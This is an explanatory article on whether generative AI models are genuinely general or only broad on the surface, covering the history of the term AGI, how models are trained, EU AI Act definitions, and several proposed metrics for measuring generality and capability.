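# Narrow and General AI: Whether Generative Models Are General or Only Broad on the Surface

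## What "narrow" and "general" mean when applied to AI systems

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a system narrow when it does one kind of task, or a few closely related ones, and general when it can do many kinds. A chess program is narrow. The usual example of general intelligence is a human being, since the same person can learn to cook, keep accounts and play chess. Generative models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to classify. They produce text, images or other content in answer to a written request, or prompt, and they look general because they respond on almost any subject. Whether they are general depends on whether they have an ability that carries over from task to task or only a large stock of skills that developers trained separately and made available through one text box. It also depends on what "general" means, and researchers, companies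 and legislators use the word in several incompatible ways.

### Narrow systems and the origin of the term AGI

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Neither program could do anything else. Given a chess position, Deep Blue searched through possible continuations, scored the resulting positions with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of chess masters, and output a legal move. None of this was any use for checkers or for tasks outside games. AlphaGo learned much of its play from game records and from games against itself, so its engineers had to write far less strategy into it, but it could still only take in positions on a 19-by-19 board and output Go moves.

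Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, recalls that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a research programme that aimed to build machines able to perform any task that only humans could do until then. The field mostly produced narrow systems instead, largely because of its methods. A programmer who writes rules by hand has to write new ones for each subject, since rules for chess contain nothing about medicine. Researchers were also drawn to games because they have a fixed set of moves and a clear winner, so anyone could see whether a program had improved.

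Machine learning replaced many of the hand-written rules, but the systems remained narrow. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised learning as starting from a task, which the developer specifies as a set of inputs, each paired with the correct output. For a credit model, the inputs might be loan applications and the outputs whether each borrower repaid. The developer trains the system to reproduce the known answers, hoping it will also be right about new applicants. A task in this sense is a job with a given kind of input and output and a standard for a good answer. A domain is the wider subject area that tasks belong to, such as consumer credit or radiology.

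A model's training distribution is the population of cases its training examples come from, including how often each kind of case occurs. If all the examples concern salaried applicants in one country, the model's record on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on freelancers in another. To test the model, developers hold back some of the examples during training, then compare the model's outputs on them with the known answers. This gives a clean measurement of performance on one task, for cases like those in training.

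AI researchers adopted the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a protest against this state of affairs. Its first known use was in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, where few people noticed it. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as the title for a book of essays, and it caught on. Goertzel's circle had held on to the old ambition through the 1990s, a lean period for AI. According to Musser, in the September 2026 magazine article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Goertzel remembers that people who talked of building real thinking machines were regarded as cranks.

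Goertzel and his colleagues regarded the human level of intelligence as an arbitrary point that machines would one day pass. Musser observes that people now tend to conflate generality with superhuman intelligence, but the two are worth distinguishing. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the early large language models (generative models for text) wrote clumsily but could attempt many kinds of task. A system's capability is the difficulty of the tasks it can do, and this can increase without the system taking on any new kind of task, as it has in chess programs for decades.

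### How developers build a generative model

The making of a generative model starts with a corpus, a very large collection of text and often images and sound, much of it from the internet. Developers clean it, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. Then comes pre-training. For a text model the exercise is prediction: given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training algorithm compares this with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is

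error = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

The error, measured in natural logarithms, is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average error. Researchers call this self-supervision because the right answers are already in the text, so no human has to label anything.

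Strictly speaking, then, a language model has one training task at this stage, just as AlphaGo had, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. But predicting text draws on a much wider range of knowledge and skills. To predict what follows "the French word for dog is", a model needs some French; after "17 × 4 =" it needs arithmetic; near the end of a detective story it helps to have kept track of the suspects. A corpus of trillions of tokens contains all of these and much else. During training, the model builds an internal representation of words and their relations, which Wang and colleagues say makes it usable for many tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. They leave open whether this representation amounts to meaning.

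What pre-training yields is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant: given a question, it may continue with more questions. Developers therefore go on to post-training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describe the main methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning is further training on examples from a chosen field. A developer might, for instance, continue training on a large collection of radiological images.
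- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the outputs that people prefer.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits work where correctness is open to checking, such as mathematics and code.

In post-training, the developer chooses which tasks to train the model on, which is partly a return to how narrow systems were built. This matters more now because Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. If a model excels in mathematics competitions after training on many competition-style problems, its success may draw on a broad ability, or it may be closer to AlphaGo's success at Go. Wang and colleagues argue that post-training customizes a general model without making it task-specific, since the model still relies on the same internal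 representation. That is a reasonable answer for a regulator who has to sort models into two classes, but it does not show how much of a particular skill came from pre-training and how much from post-training.

The last step is to put the model in a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act, such as a web browser or a place to run code. Bengio and colleagues call this software "scaffolding". They distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can pass the numbers to a calculator, so that the system gets the product right. A claim that "the AI" can or cannot do something is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether "the AI" means the bare model or the model in a harness.

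### What a system accepts, what it does well and what it can learn

In older systems, the limits of the interface roughly matched the limits of the system's competence. Deep Blue, for example, gave users no way to ask a legal question. With a text box, the two no longer match. Given any string of characters, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so it can always produce a continuation, and its training makes that continuation resemble the text that would normally follow. Developers train models to refuse some requests and to admit ignorance in some cases. Still, as Rehak points out, a prompt always gets some response, and judging whether that response is useful can take considerable knowledge of the subject.

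The effect is older than generative models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It inserted words from the user's sentence into ready-made questions, or replied with stock phrases such as "Please go on." To Weizenbaum's dismay, people credited it with empathy and a personality. ELIZA accepted any English sentence on any subject and nearly always gave a passable reply. A program has a broad surface if it accepts and answers requests on almost any subject, whatever the quality of its answers, and ELIZA shows that a program can easily have one with almost no competence.

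A claim that a system does a task well needs a stated standard, such as that a contract summary omits no obligation or that code passes its tests. A system's task breadth is the range of distinct tasks it does to such a standard. This is different from the range of subjects it can handle. Speech-recognition software can transcribe a talk on any subject, from gardening to constitutional law, but it does only one task.

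A system's ability to learn new tasks is another separate consideration. A system could in principle do ten thousand tasks well because its training included all of them, yet fail at the next one. An adult who has never seen a particular board game can read the rules and play sensibly the same evening, whereas Deep Blue would have needed new software. Language models fall somewhere between. They can often follow instructions or a few examples of a new task given in the prompt. Developers can also fine-tune them, and Wang and colleagues stress that this takes much less work than adapting task-specific systems, where a new task usually means building a new model from scratch. But engineers carry out the fine-tuning with data they have selected, so it is weaker evidence of an ability to learn than a person picking up a game from its rules.

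Most evidence about generative models comes from benchmarks, which measure performance on a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring. The test for a credit model is obvious because the developer knows the intended task, can define the range of inputs and can expect another evaluator to get the same result. Wang and colleagues argue that all three advantages disappear with general-purpose models. Evaluators have no single task to test, so they choose broad properties such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, write scenarios meant to require them (typically multiple-choice or yes/no questions), and treat the total score as a sign of the property. The scenarios often bear little resemblance to what people use the models for. A high score is good evidence of how a model performs on the test items, but extending it to other tasks requires the disputed assumption that a common ability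 lies behind both.

### "General-purpose AI" in law and policy

The European Union's AI Act defined general-purpose AI models while the meaning of "general" was still in dispute. Under Article 3(63), such a model displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. Large generative models are the typical example, according to the Act's *Recital 99*, because they generate content flexibly enough to serve many distinct tasks. The definition doesn't specify how to measure generality, how many tasks a model must perform or how well it must perform them. Its wording was heavily criticised when the final text came out, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

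As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The amount of computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. By the common estimate of six operations per weight per token, 10²³ operations are enough to train a model with one billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. The rule includes language because, in the Commission's view, models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of capabilities than any other kind of output does.

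The European Commission leaves room to use benchmarks later because it considers computation an imperfect proxy for generality. For example, a model built only to transcribe speech, with ten times the threshold amount of computation, meets both parts of the rule because its output is text. The Commission still excludes it because it does one narrow set of tasks. A chess or weather model of the same size is also excluded. Conversely, a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. The threshold therefore only shifts the presumption, and doubtful cases depend on terms the Act does not define. The Commission did not base the threshold on any measurement of generality. It changed the number after the public consultation because it had decided that several small models on its reference list, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely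 for research, were not the kind of model the Act should cover.

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI differently, as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialized function. Their list includes AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, which work on biological molecules and cannot hold a conversation, because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks. A model that learned to predict protein structure can also be used to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design cyclic peptides (short ring-shaped chains of amino acids). The Commission's guidelines contain no ruling on protein models, but a model that generates no language, images or video fails the rule of thumb and would have to qualify under the exception. AlphaFold 3 may therefore be general-purpose under the report's definition but not under the Commission's, even without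 disagreement about what it can do, because the report gives weight to reuse within a domain and the Commission to reach across subjects.

Neither test was meant to detect general intelligence. The Act's category determines which companies must give documentation to regulators and to the businesses that build on their models, so a low bar is sensible. Under Recital 98, a model with a billion weights and a large self-supervised training run should count as displaying significant generality, and models of that size can run on a phone. Article 3(63) does not require that a model cope with tasks unlike those in its training, or that it be reliable on easy tasks when it succeeds on hard ones. The higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes a "systemic risk", concerns how capable and influential a model is and adds no requirement about its range.

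The same chatbot can therefore receive three different labels. Under European law it is general-purpose. Rehak classes every existing system, including large language models, as domain-specific, and calls "general purpose" a misleading marketing term. His objection that usefulness varies greatly from task to task is a fair reason not to infer competence from surface breadth. But he reserves "AGI" for systems with consciousness, motivation and emotions, which puts a language model in the same class as a chess program, however many tasks the model can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when models began to have language. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and a model can fall short of that definition while meeting every condition of Article 3(63).

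## Generality as the number of tasks a system can do

In the simplest of these senses, a system is more general the more tasks it can do. Measuring generality this way requires choosing which tasks to count and how much weight to give each one.

### Expected performance over a set of tasks

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose a formula that makes both choices explicit. They want evaluators to stop trying to measure "intelligence", which has no agreed definition and, in their view, predicts little about practical performance. Models that lead on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, do not necessarily lead on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They suggest measuring generality directly:

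generality of a model = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

- t is a single task, taken from a set of tasks that may be infinite.
- f(t) is the model's score on that task, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Q is a probability distribution over the tasks. It gives each task a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
- E stands for expected value. For a finite list of tasks, it means multiplying each score by the task's weight and adding up the results.

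The result is the model's expected score on a task drawn at random from Q. If f(t) is 1 when the model meets the standard and 0 otherwise, this is the weighted share of tasks the model can do, which is close to what people mean by breadth. If f(t) allows partial scores, the result mixes breadth and quality. A model that gets half marks on every task then gets the same result as one that gets full marks on half the tasks by weight and nothing on the rest, although a user would find them very different.

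Suppose system A scores 90% on coding, 60% on work with documents and 10% on unfamiliar games, while system B scores 60% on all three. An evaluator who cares mostly about office software might give the tasks weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. System A then gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 73%. With equal weights, it gets 53%. System B gets 60% in both cases.

| System | Coding | Documents | Unfamiliar games | Weights 0.6/0.3/0.1 | Equal weights |
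|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 10% | 73% | 53% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

So the choice of weights decides not only how general system A looks but also which of the two systems is the more general.

An equal-weight average depends on how the evaluator divides up the tasks, so equal weighting isn't neutral. If the evaluator splits coding into four tasks, one for each of four programming languages, and system A scores 90% on each, its average rises from 53% to 72% even though the system hasn't changed. If the evaluator instead lists ten unfamiliar games separately, and the system scores 10% on each, the average falls to 21%. An evaluator can prevent this by dividing the original weight of coding among the four languages, but then someone has to justify that weight.

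More tests alone do not solve the problem. Dhar and colleagues show that averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks should give an estimate about ten times as precise as one task. This holds if evaluators draw the tasks independently from Q, but in practice they tend to use existing tests, many of them in subjects such as coding and mathematics where a computer can check the answers. Evaluators can learn very little about a system's skill at board games from a hundred Python tests.

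To argue that generality needs no fixed list of tasks, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports and succeeds. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" that would produce skill at every sport, and doesn't find one that works. The example is less persuasive than it looks, because the successful engineer's Q already includes polo. If it hadn't, that robot would probably have failed at polo too. Q can change over time, which is an advantage over a fixed benchmark, but someone still has to decide what goes into it.

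### Which tasks belong in the set

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether they cover anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter chose the widest scope. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined the intelligence of an agent π as

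Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

An environment is anything a computer program could simulate that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as noughts and crosses or a simulated factory. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ, which is at most 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. If that program is ten bits long, the environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and if it is twenty bits long, the weight is about one in a million. The sum has the same form as Dhar and colleagues' formula, with reward as the score, but its weights come from a mathematical rule instead of an evaluator's interests.

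Hutter also described the agent that does best by this measure, which he called AIXI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that AIXI combines a theory of sequential decisions with Solomonoff induction, which predicts by considering every program that could have produced the data so far and giving the most weight to short ones. Neither AIXI nor Kolmogorov complexity is computable, and the value of Kolmogorov complexity depends somewhat on the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter admitted that their definition would need further work before it could become a practical test. The definition shows that generality can have a precise meaning without reference to human beings, but it can't be used to determine which of two chatbots is more general. Its weights also have little to do with most people's concerns, because any one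 realistic workplace would take a very long program to simulate and would therefore count for almost nothing.

"Everything humans can do" can mean what one person can do or what the whole species can do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, and excludes the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. A system that matched an educated adult on every test but never produced a first-rate scientific theory would be an AGI by this definition but not by Hassabis's.

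Restricting the set to important tasks removes many pointless ones, such as memorising random tables of numbers, but it also gives whoever decides what is important control over the result. Goldfeder and colleagues, who favour this kind of restriction, require tasks outside the human range to have "utility" but leave others to define it. One possible measure of importance is pay, which OpenAI's definition uses when it refers to economically valuable work.

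### What the No Free Lunch theorem assumes

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the widest scope as unachievable. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, and paraphrase it as "no single learning algorithm or search strategy works best on every problem." More specifically, Wolpert and Macready proved that any two search strategies perform the same on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

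Wolpert had also proved a counterpart for learning. Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answers to some questions and has to predict the answers to three more. If the eight possible patterns of those three answers are equally likely, whatever the learner has already seen, a prediction for any one question is right in four patterns and wrong in the other four. Every method therefore averages 1.5 correct answers out of three. Looking for regularities in the earlier answers works no better than tossing a coin, or than finding a regularity and betting against it.

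The result depends on counting every possible pattern equally, which in the earlier formula means spreading Q evenly over all conceivable problems. Most of these patterns are noise, with nothing for a learner to find. The problems that people and machines actually meet are a tiny and much more regular part of that space, because today's weather resembles yesterday's, sentences follow grammar and dropped objects fall. Within that part, one method can be better than another on average, and the theorem doesn't prevent a single system from doing well on all of it. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to Legg and Hutter's definition, because their weights favour environments with short programs.

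Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that if a system divides its finite energy among an infinite number of tasks, the share for each approaches zero. But energy spent on one task can also help with others. Someone who has learned to read does not have to learn again for each new book. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, but point out that it can also hurt when they compete for the same capacity in the model. They therefore expect a system that concentrates on folding proteins, as AlphaFold does, to do it better than one that also has to fold laundry.

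Goldfeder and colleagues may well be right about which system would perform best, but task breadth requires a system to meet a standard, not to beat every specialist. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist does but still practises a broader kind of medicine. They also observe that some large models route each query to a specialised part of the network, which they treat as evidence that specialisation works better even inside systems that look general. They may be right, but a count of tasks doesn't depend on how a system works inside. A bundle of ten thousand specialist programs has the same task breadth as a single program with one flexible ability, provided both meet the standard on the same ten thousand tasks.

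### Whether humans are general

Most definitions of AGI treat humans as the model of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, think this is a mistake. They distinguish two claims that people often conflate. The first is that an average educated adult already has a wide range of general skills, such as planning, abstract thought and spatial reasoning. The second is that human intelligence is general because people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both claims circular, since anyone who defines generality by what humans do will find that humans have it.

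They argue that evolution gave humans the skills that mattered for survival. We find walking easy and chess hard, while for computers it has been the other way round, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player of all time, yet he plays much worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. In their view, he seems good at chess only in comparison with other people. We feel general because we don't notice the tasks we can't do, such as navigating by echo, as some animals do.

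Hassabis had answered LeCun on X in December 2025, writing that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which in Legg and Hutter's sense is the ability to do well in all computable environments. Hassabis instead claims that the brain, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans are general in neither sense. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

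Hassabis's standard is very easy to meet under his idealisation of unlimited time and memory, because a home computer could then carry out any computation, and nobody would call it generally intelligent on that account. He does say "learn", which requires more than carrying out a program, but the idealisation leaves out how much a brain can learn within a lifetime. The argument that humans are not general also has a weakness, because the possible problems that humans cannot handle are mostly the patternless ones from the No Free Lunch theorem, and no other system can learn those either. Carlsen's defeats by computers show that human capability at chess is limited, but chess is still something humans can do unless "doing" chess means playing as well as the best machine.

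LeCun and Hassabis disagree largely about which set of tasks deserves the word "general", and this has little bearing on how they judge current models. Kahn reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI and listed continual learning, long-term memory and learning from a few examples among the gaps. LeCun went further and said that large language models would never get there. Goldfeder and colleagues propose dropping the term AGI and rating systems by how quickly they adapt to new tasks.

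### Three attempts to grade breadth

Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, proposed a grid that keeps breadth apart from quality. As *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes them, performance is the depth of a system's capabilities compared with humans on a given task, and generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". The performance levels run as follows:

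- Level 0 contains systems without AI.
- Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
- Level 2, "Competent", means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, "Expert", means at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Virtuoso", means at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "Superhuman", means better than all humans.

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, for example, is a Virtuoso narrow AI. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

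Later papers disagree about where the grid places chatbots. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues classed the systems of the time as Competent narrow AI and not as any level of AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI. The version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) shows how both readings could arise. It lists ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini under Emerging AGI, and it also lists the best language models under Competent narrow AI, but only for some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. The cell for Competent AGI is empty. On this grid, a 2023 chatbot was roughly as capable as an unskilled person across the whole range of tasks and as a typical skilled adult on a few of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* mentions only the narrow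 classification.

This improves on a single average, because a system that writes excellent essays but falls short on most other tasks does not qualify as Competent AGI. But "most" again depends on which tasks are listed. A system could meet the Competent standard on most tasks in one evaluator's list but not in another's.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade breadth on a scale of its own, with five degrees above zero:

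| Grade | Range of tasks |
|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no carry-over even to closely related domains |
| G.2 | A family of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Several domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive tasks |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains |

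AlphaGo is at G.1 on this scale. The lower grades are easy to apply, and they separate a program that plays only Go from one that plays many board games, which a simple division into narrow and general would not. The boundary between G.3 and G.4, which matters most for chatbots, is harder to apply. The scale lacks the agreed list of domains and the standard of mastery needed to decide whether a model has mastered several domains or most of them.

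Hendrycks and colleagues list ten domains of ability, which they derive from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this model of human abilities over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It divides intelligence into broad abilities and then into many narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as movement and touch. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% would mean AGI.

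| Domain | What the tests cover, for example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, comparing sounds, following a film | 2 | 4 |
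| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising images, mentally rotating shapes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each test is a task description with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and people can grade the answers by hand. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact test, but two graders may arrive at different totals. The examples are also specific to English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests, including this one, still miss part of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance, and it proposes another taxonomy.

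The 57% figure describes a model from August 2025, so it would be wrong to apply it to the models of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a full rescoring. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the domain scores from the original table.

The total depends on the weights, as it did for system A. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to give priority to breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Moving a mouse pointer quickly, which is part of the speed domain, is worth one point, the same as planning, which is part of on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which resemble a school curriculum. If these three had been a single domain, leaving eight domains of equal weight, its total would have been about 47%.

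### How an average can hide a zero

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, yet its total was more than half of the maximum. A model with full marks in nine domains and none in memory would score 90%, the same as a model with 90% in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same objection to equal weights, noting that a system with 90% for speed and zero for memory storage still gets nine points from the two domains, though it retains nothing from one session to the next.

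The zero also depends on what counts as the system. Developers often make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a very long input, or a search tool that fetches stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give a brittle illusion of generality, because long inputs take a lot of computation and don't scale to weeks of accumulated experience. That objection is reasonable when evaluating the model alone. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do with the software around it might still give some credit for remembering through notes, as people do with a diary.

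Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, leaves the ten scores as they are and changes the average. He uses the family of power means,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores and p controls how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For two domains with scores of 100% and 25%, the ordinary average is 62.5%, the geometric mean 50%, the harmonic mean 40% and the minimum 25%.

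Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. The result falls to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0, and practically zero at p = −1. He then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 to get a single score, which is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He thinks these scores are more realistic partly because they are close to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests, such as ARC-AGI-2, where versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18%. The resemblance is weak evidence, since the percentage on any test depends on how hard its designers made the questions.

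GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0%, because one zero makes the product of all the scores zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with a tiny floor, in effect one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1% of full marks, the same formula would give about 39% for the geometric mean and about 36% for the combined score. Much of the difference between his result and the ordinary average therefore comes from a technical constant with no psychological meaning. His general point still holds, because GPT-5's profile is uneven under any of these choices, but the figure of 24% deserves little weight.

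*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction, and sets a threshold for each family. A system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family meets that family's threshold. Because scores aren't averaged across families, excellent reasoning can't compensate for poor memory.

Strict rules like these are even more sensitive than an average to the choice of domains. Adding one domain in which a system scores zero lowers an ordinary average by about a tenth but reduces a geometric mean to zero. Dividing a domain into parts can also change the result sharply. In Fourati's figures, GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning as a whole, but the geometric mean of that domain's five parts, weighted by their points, is 19%, because the model scored zero on one small part. The same rules can give absurd results for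 people. A person who has been deaf from birth might score zero for auditory processing, and would then have a geometric mean of zero, although nobody would call her intelligence narrow. A strict rule is fair only if the evaluator first decides which domains are essential and can explain why. Memory storage is easier to defend as essential than hearing, since a system that keeps nothing from one day to the next cannot learn a job.

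Before looking at a system, the evaluator chooses tasks from many domains, sets a weight and a standard for each task, and decides which domains are essential. The system is general if it meets the standard on tasks that carry most of the weight and does not fail completely in any essential domain. A narrow system that only looks broad accepts every task but meets the standard on only a few, or only on a group of closely related ones. On the 2025 scores, GPT-5 was far broader than AlphaGo but still failed this test if lasting memory is essential.

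## Generality as even performance up to a level of difficulty

Counting the tasks a system can do ignores how hard they are. Long division and proving a new theorem are both mathematics, but most people would expect anyone who can prove the theorem to be able to do long division too. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) built a definition of generality on this expectation in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Because every agent has limited resources and none can do everything, they call an agent fully general if it can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty. They treat how high that level is as a separate quantity, capability.

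### Capability, spread and generality

An evaluator starts with a set of tasks and a difficulty rating h for each. The agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h is ψ(h), and a plot of ψ(h) against h is the agent characteristic curve. For a fully general agent the curve is a single step, with success every time up to some difficulty and never beyond it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate three quantities from the curve, with both integrals running from zero difficulty upwards:

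- Capability is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh.
- Spread is S = √(2∫hψ(h) dh − Ψ²), which measures how far the curve departs from a single step.
- Generality is Γ = 1/S.

The formula for spread depends on how far the average difficulty of an agent's successes exceeds half its capability. If an agent succeeds at everything up to difficulty 5 and at nothing harder, its capability is 5 and the average difficulty of its successes is 2.5. There is no excess, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. If the agent loses some of the easy successes and gains as many hard ones, its capability is still 5, but the average difficulty of its successes rises above 2.5, and the spread grows with the excess.

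Four imaginary systems with the same capability show the difference:

| System | Success rate | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect step | Always up to 5, never beyond | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Steady | Always up to 4, half the time from 4 to 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Patchy | Half the time from 0 to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Inverted | Never up to 5, always from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

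For the steady system, the area under the curve is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5. The integral of hψ(h) is 8 up to difficulty 4 and 5 from 4 to 6, for a total of 13. The spread is therefore √(26 − 25) = 1. For the patchy system, the integral is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. All four systems would average 50% on tasks drawn evenly from difficulties 0 to 10. But a user can rely on the steady system for any task below difficulty 4, while the patchy system has a 50% chance of failing each of those tasks.

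Spread is measured in the same units as difficulty, so these figures mean little without the difficulty scale. If the evaluator doubled every difficulty rating, every generality value would halve. To compare different tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use a normalised version of generality that runs from −1 for the inverted pattern, through 0 for a success rate that is the same at every difficulty, to +1 for a perfect step.

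High generality does not imply high capability. An assistant that could do every simple task and nothing else would have a perfect step at a low difficulty. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which uses an earlier version of the measure, describes two agents that both have infinite generality, although one is clearly more capable.

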